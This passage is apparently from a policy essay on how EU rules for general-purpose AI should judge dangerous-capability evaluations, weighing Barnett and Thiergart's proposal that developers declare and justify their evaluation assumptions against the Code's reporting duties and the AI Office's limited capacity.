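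Evaluators who test for the worst case don't have to guess about attackers. The AI Security Institute argues that finding dangerous capabilities requires evaluating models "at the upper limit of their abilities". Evaluators can aim for that limit, but they can't prove they have reached it. If the law required that proof, every model would fail or the regulator would have to pick an arbitrary stopping point. Worst-case testing also pushes evaluators towards the longest runs on the hardest tasks, the kind of testing that went wrong at OpenAI in July.

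In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) suggest that the right standard depends on the danger. For misuse, evaluators may be able to justify claiming they have done enough, provided they have better access to the model than the public does. For a model that might cause harm on its own, there is no human effort to compare with, so evaluators would have to get close to the "true limit" of its abilities. Barnett and Thiergart don't see how anyone could currently justify claiming to have done that.

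This division seems right, and it fits the Code reasonably well. Testing against a stated attacker, plus a safety margin, is a workable rule for misuse, but for loss of control the Code requires something that nobody yet knows how to demonstrate.

### Declaring the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators make developers publish and justify every important assumption behind their evaluations, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. If a justification is missing or inadequate, the developer would have to stop. For an existing model, they list three assumptions: that evaluators have considered all relevant routes to harm, that a model which fails the test tasks would also fail the dangerous ones, and that elicitation was adequate. Forecasting the dangers of future models requires seven more. One is that warning signs will appear early enough, in terms of training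 computation, for evaluators to catch them before the dangerous ability develops.

The Code already requires part of what Barnett and Thiergart propose. In its report to the AI Office, a developer must describe how it elicited the model's capabilities, explain its assumptions about how people will use the model, justify its safety margins, and name the foreseeable conditions under which its argument would no longer hold. The biggest difference is who decides. Under the Code, the developer determines whether the risk is acceptable, and the AI Office can challenge that decision. Barnett and Thiergart's proposal would require outside experts to find the justifications adequate before development could continue.

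Taken literally, the proposal would probably halt frontier development. Barnett and Thiergart concede that many of the assumptions can't currently be justified well, yet for high-risk systems they want each one to hold with "very high probability". If ten independent assumptions each have a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. Raising that to 95% would require each assumption to have a probability of about 99.5%. Real assumptions aren't independent, and a mistake in one doesn't always ruin the argument, but the calculation shows why an honest developer would struggle to meet this standard for a long list of assumptions.

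Some people would welcome a halt, but a regulator under pressure to avoid one would be tempted to accept weak justifications. The list could then become a formality that makes a test look more rigorous than it was. Anthropic's objection to pausing alone would also apply to a country that acted alone. Anthropic does agree that outsiders should judge these arguments, and thinks it is probably best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. It warns that developers may disagree widely about what good risk assessment is.

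Publishing a detailed threat model may also give an attacker ideas. Barnett and Thiergart would allow developers to withhold such details from the public. Under the Code, developers give the AI Office a report without redactions, except where national security law requires them, and can publish a summary where one is needed. Independent researchers may therefore never learn which attacker the developer assumed.

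The EU AI Office also has to review the justifications. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which found that the office's planned staff and budget looked inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Judging whether elicitation was adequate takes the same rare skills as doing it, and the office has to compete with developers for people who have them.

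A smaller version of the proposal would avoid some of these problems. A regulator could require developers to state the team size, budget, time and model access they assume an attacker has, without first deciding whether those assumptions are right. Such disclosure helped in the gpt-oss study, where METR could point out who was missing from the threat model because OpenAI had described its attacker.
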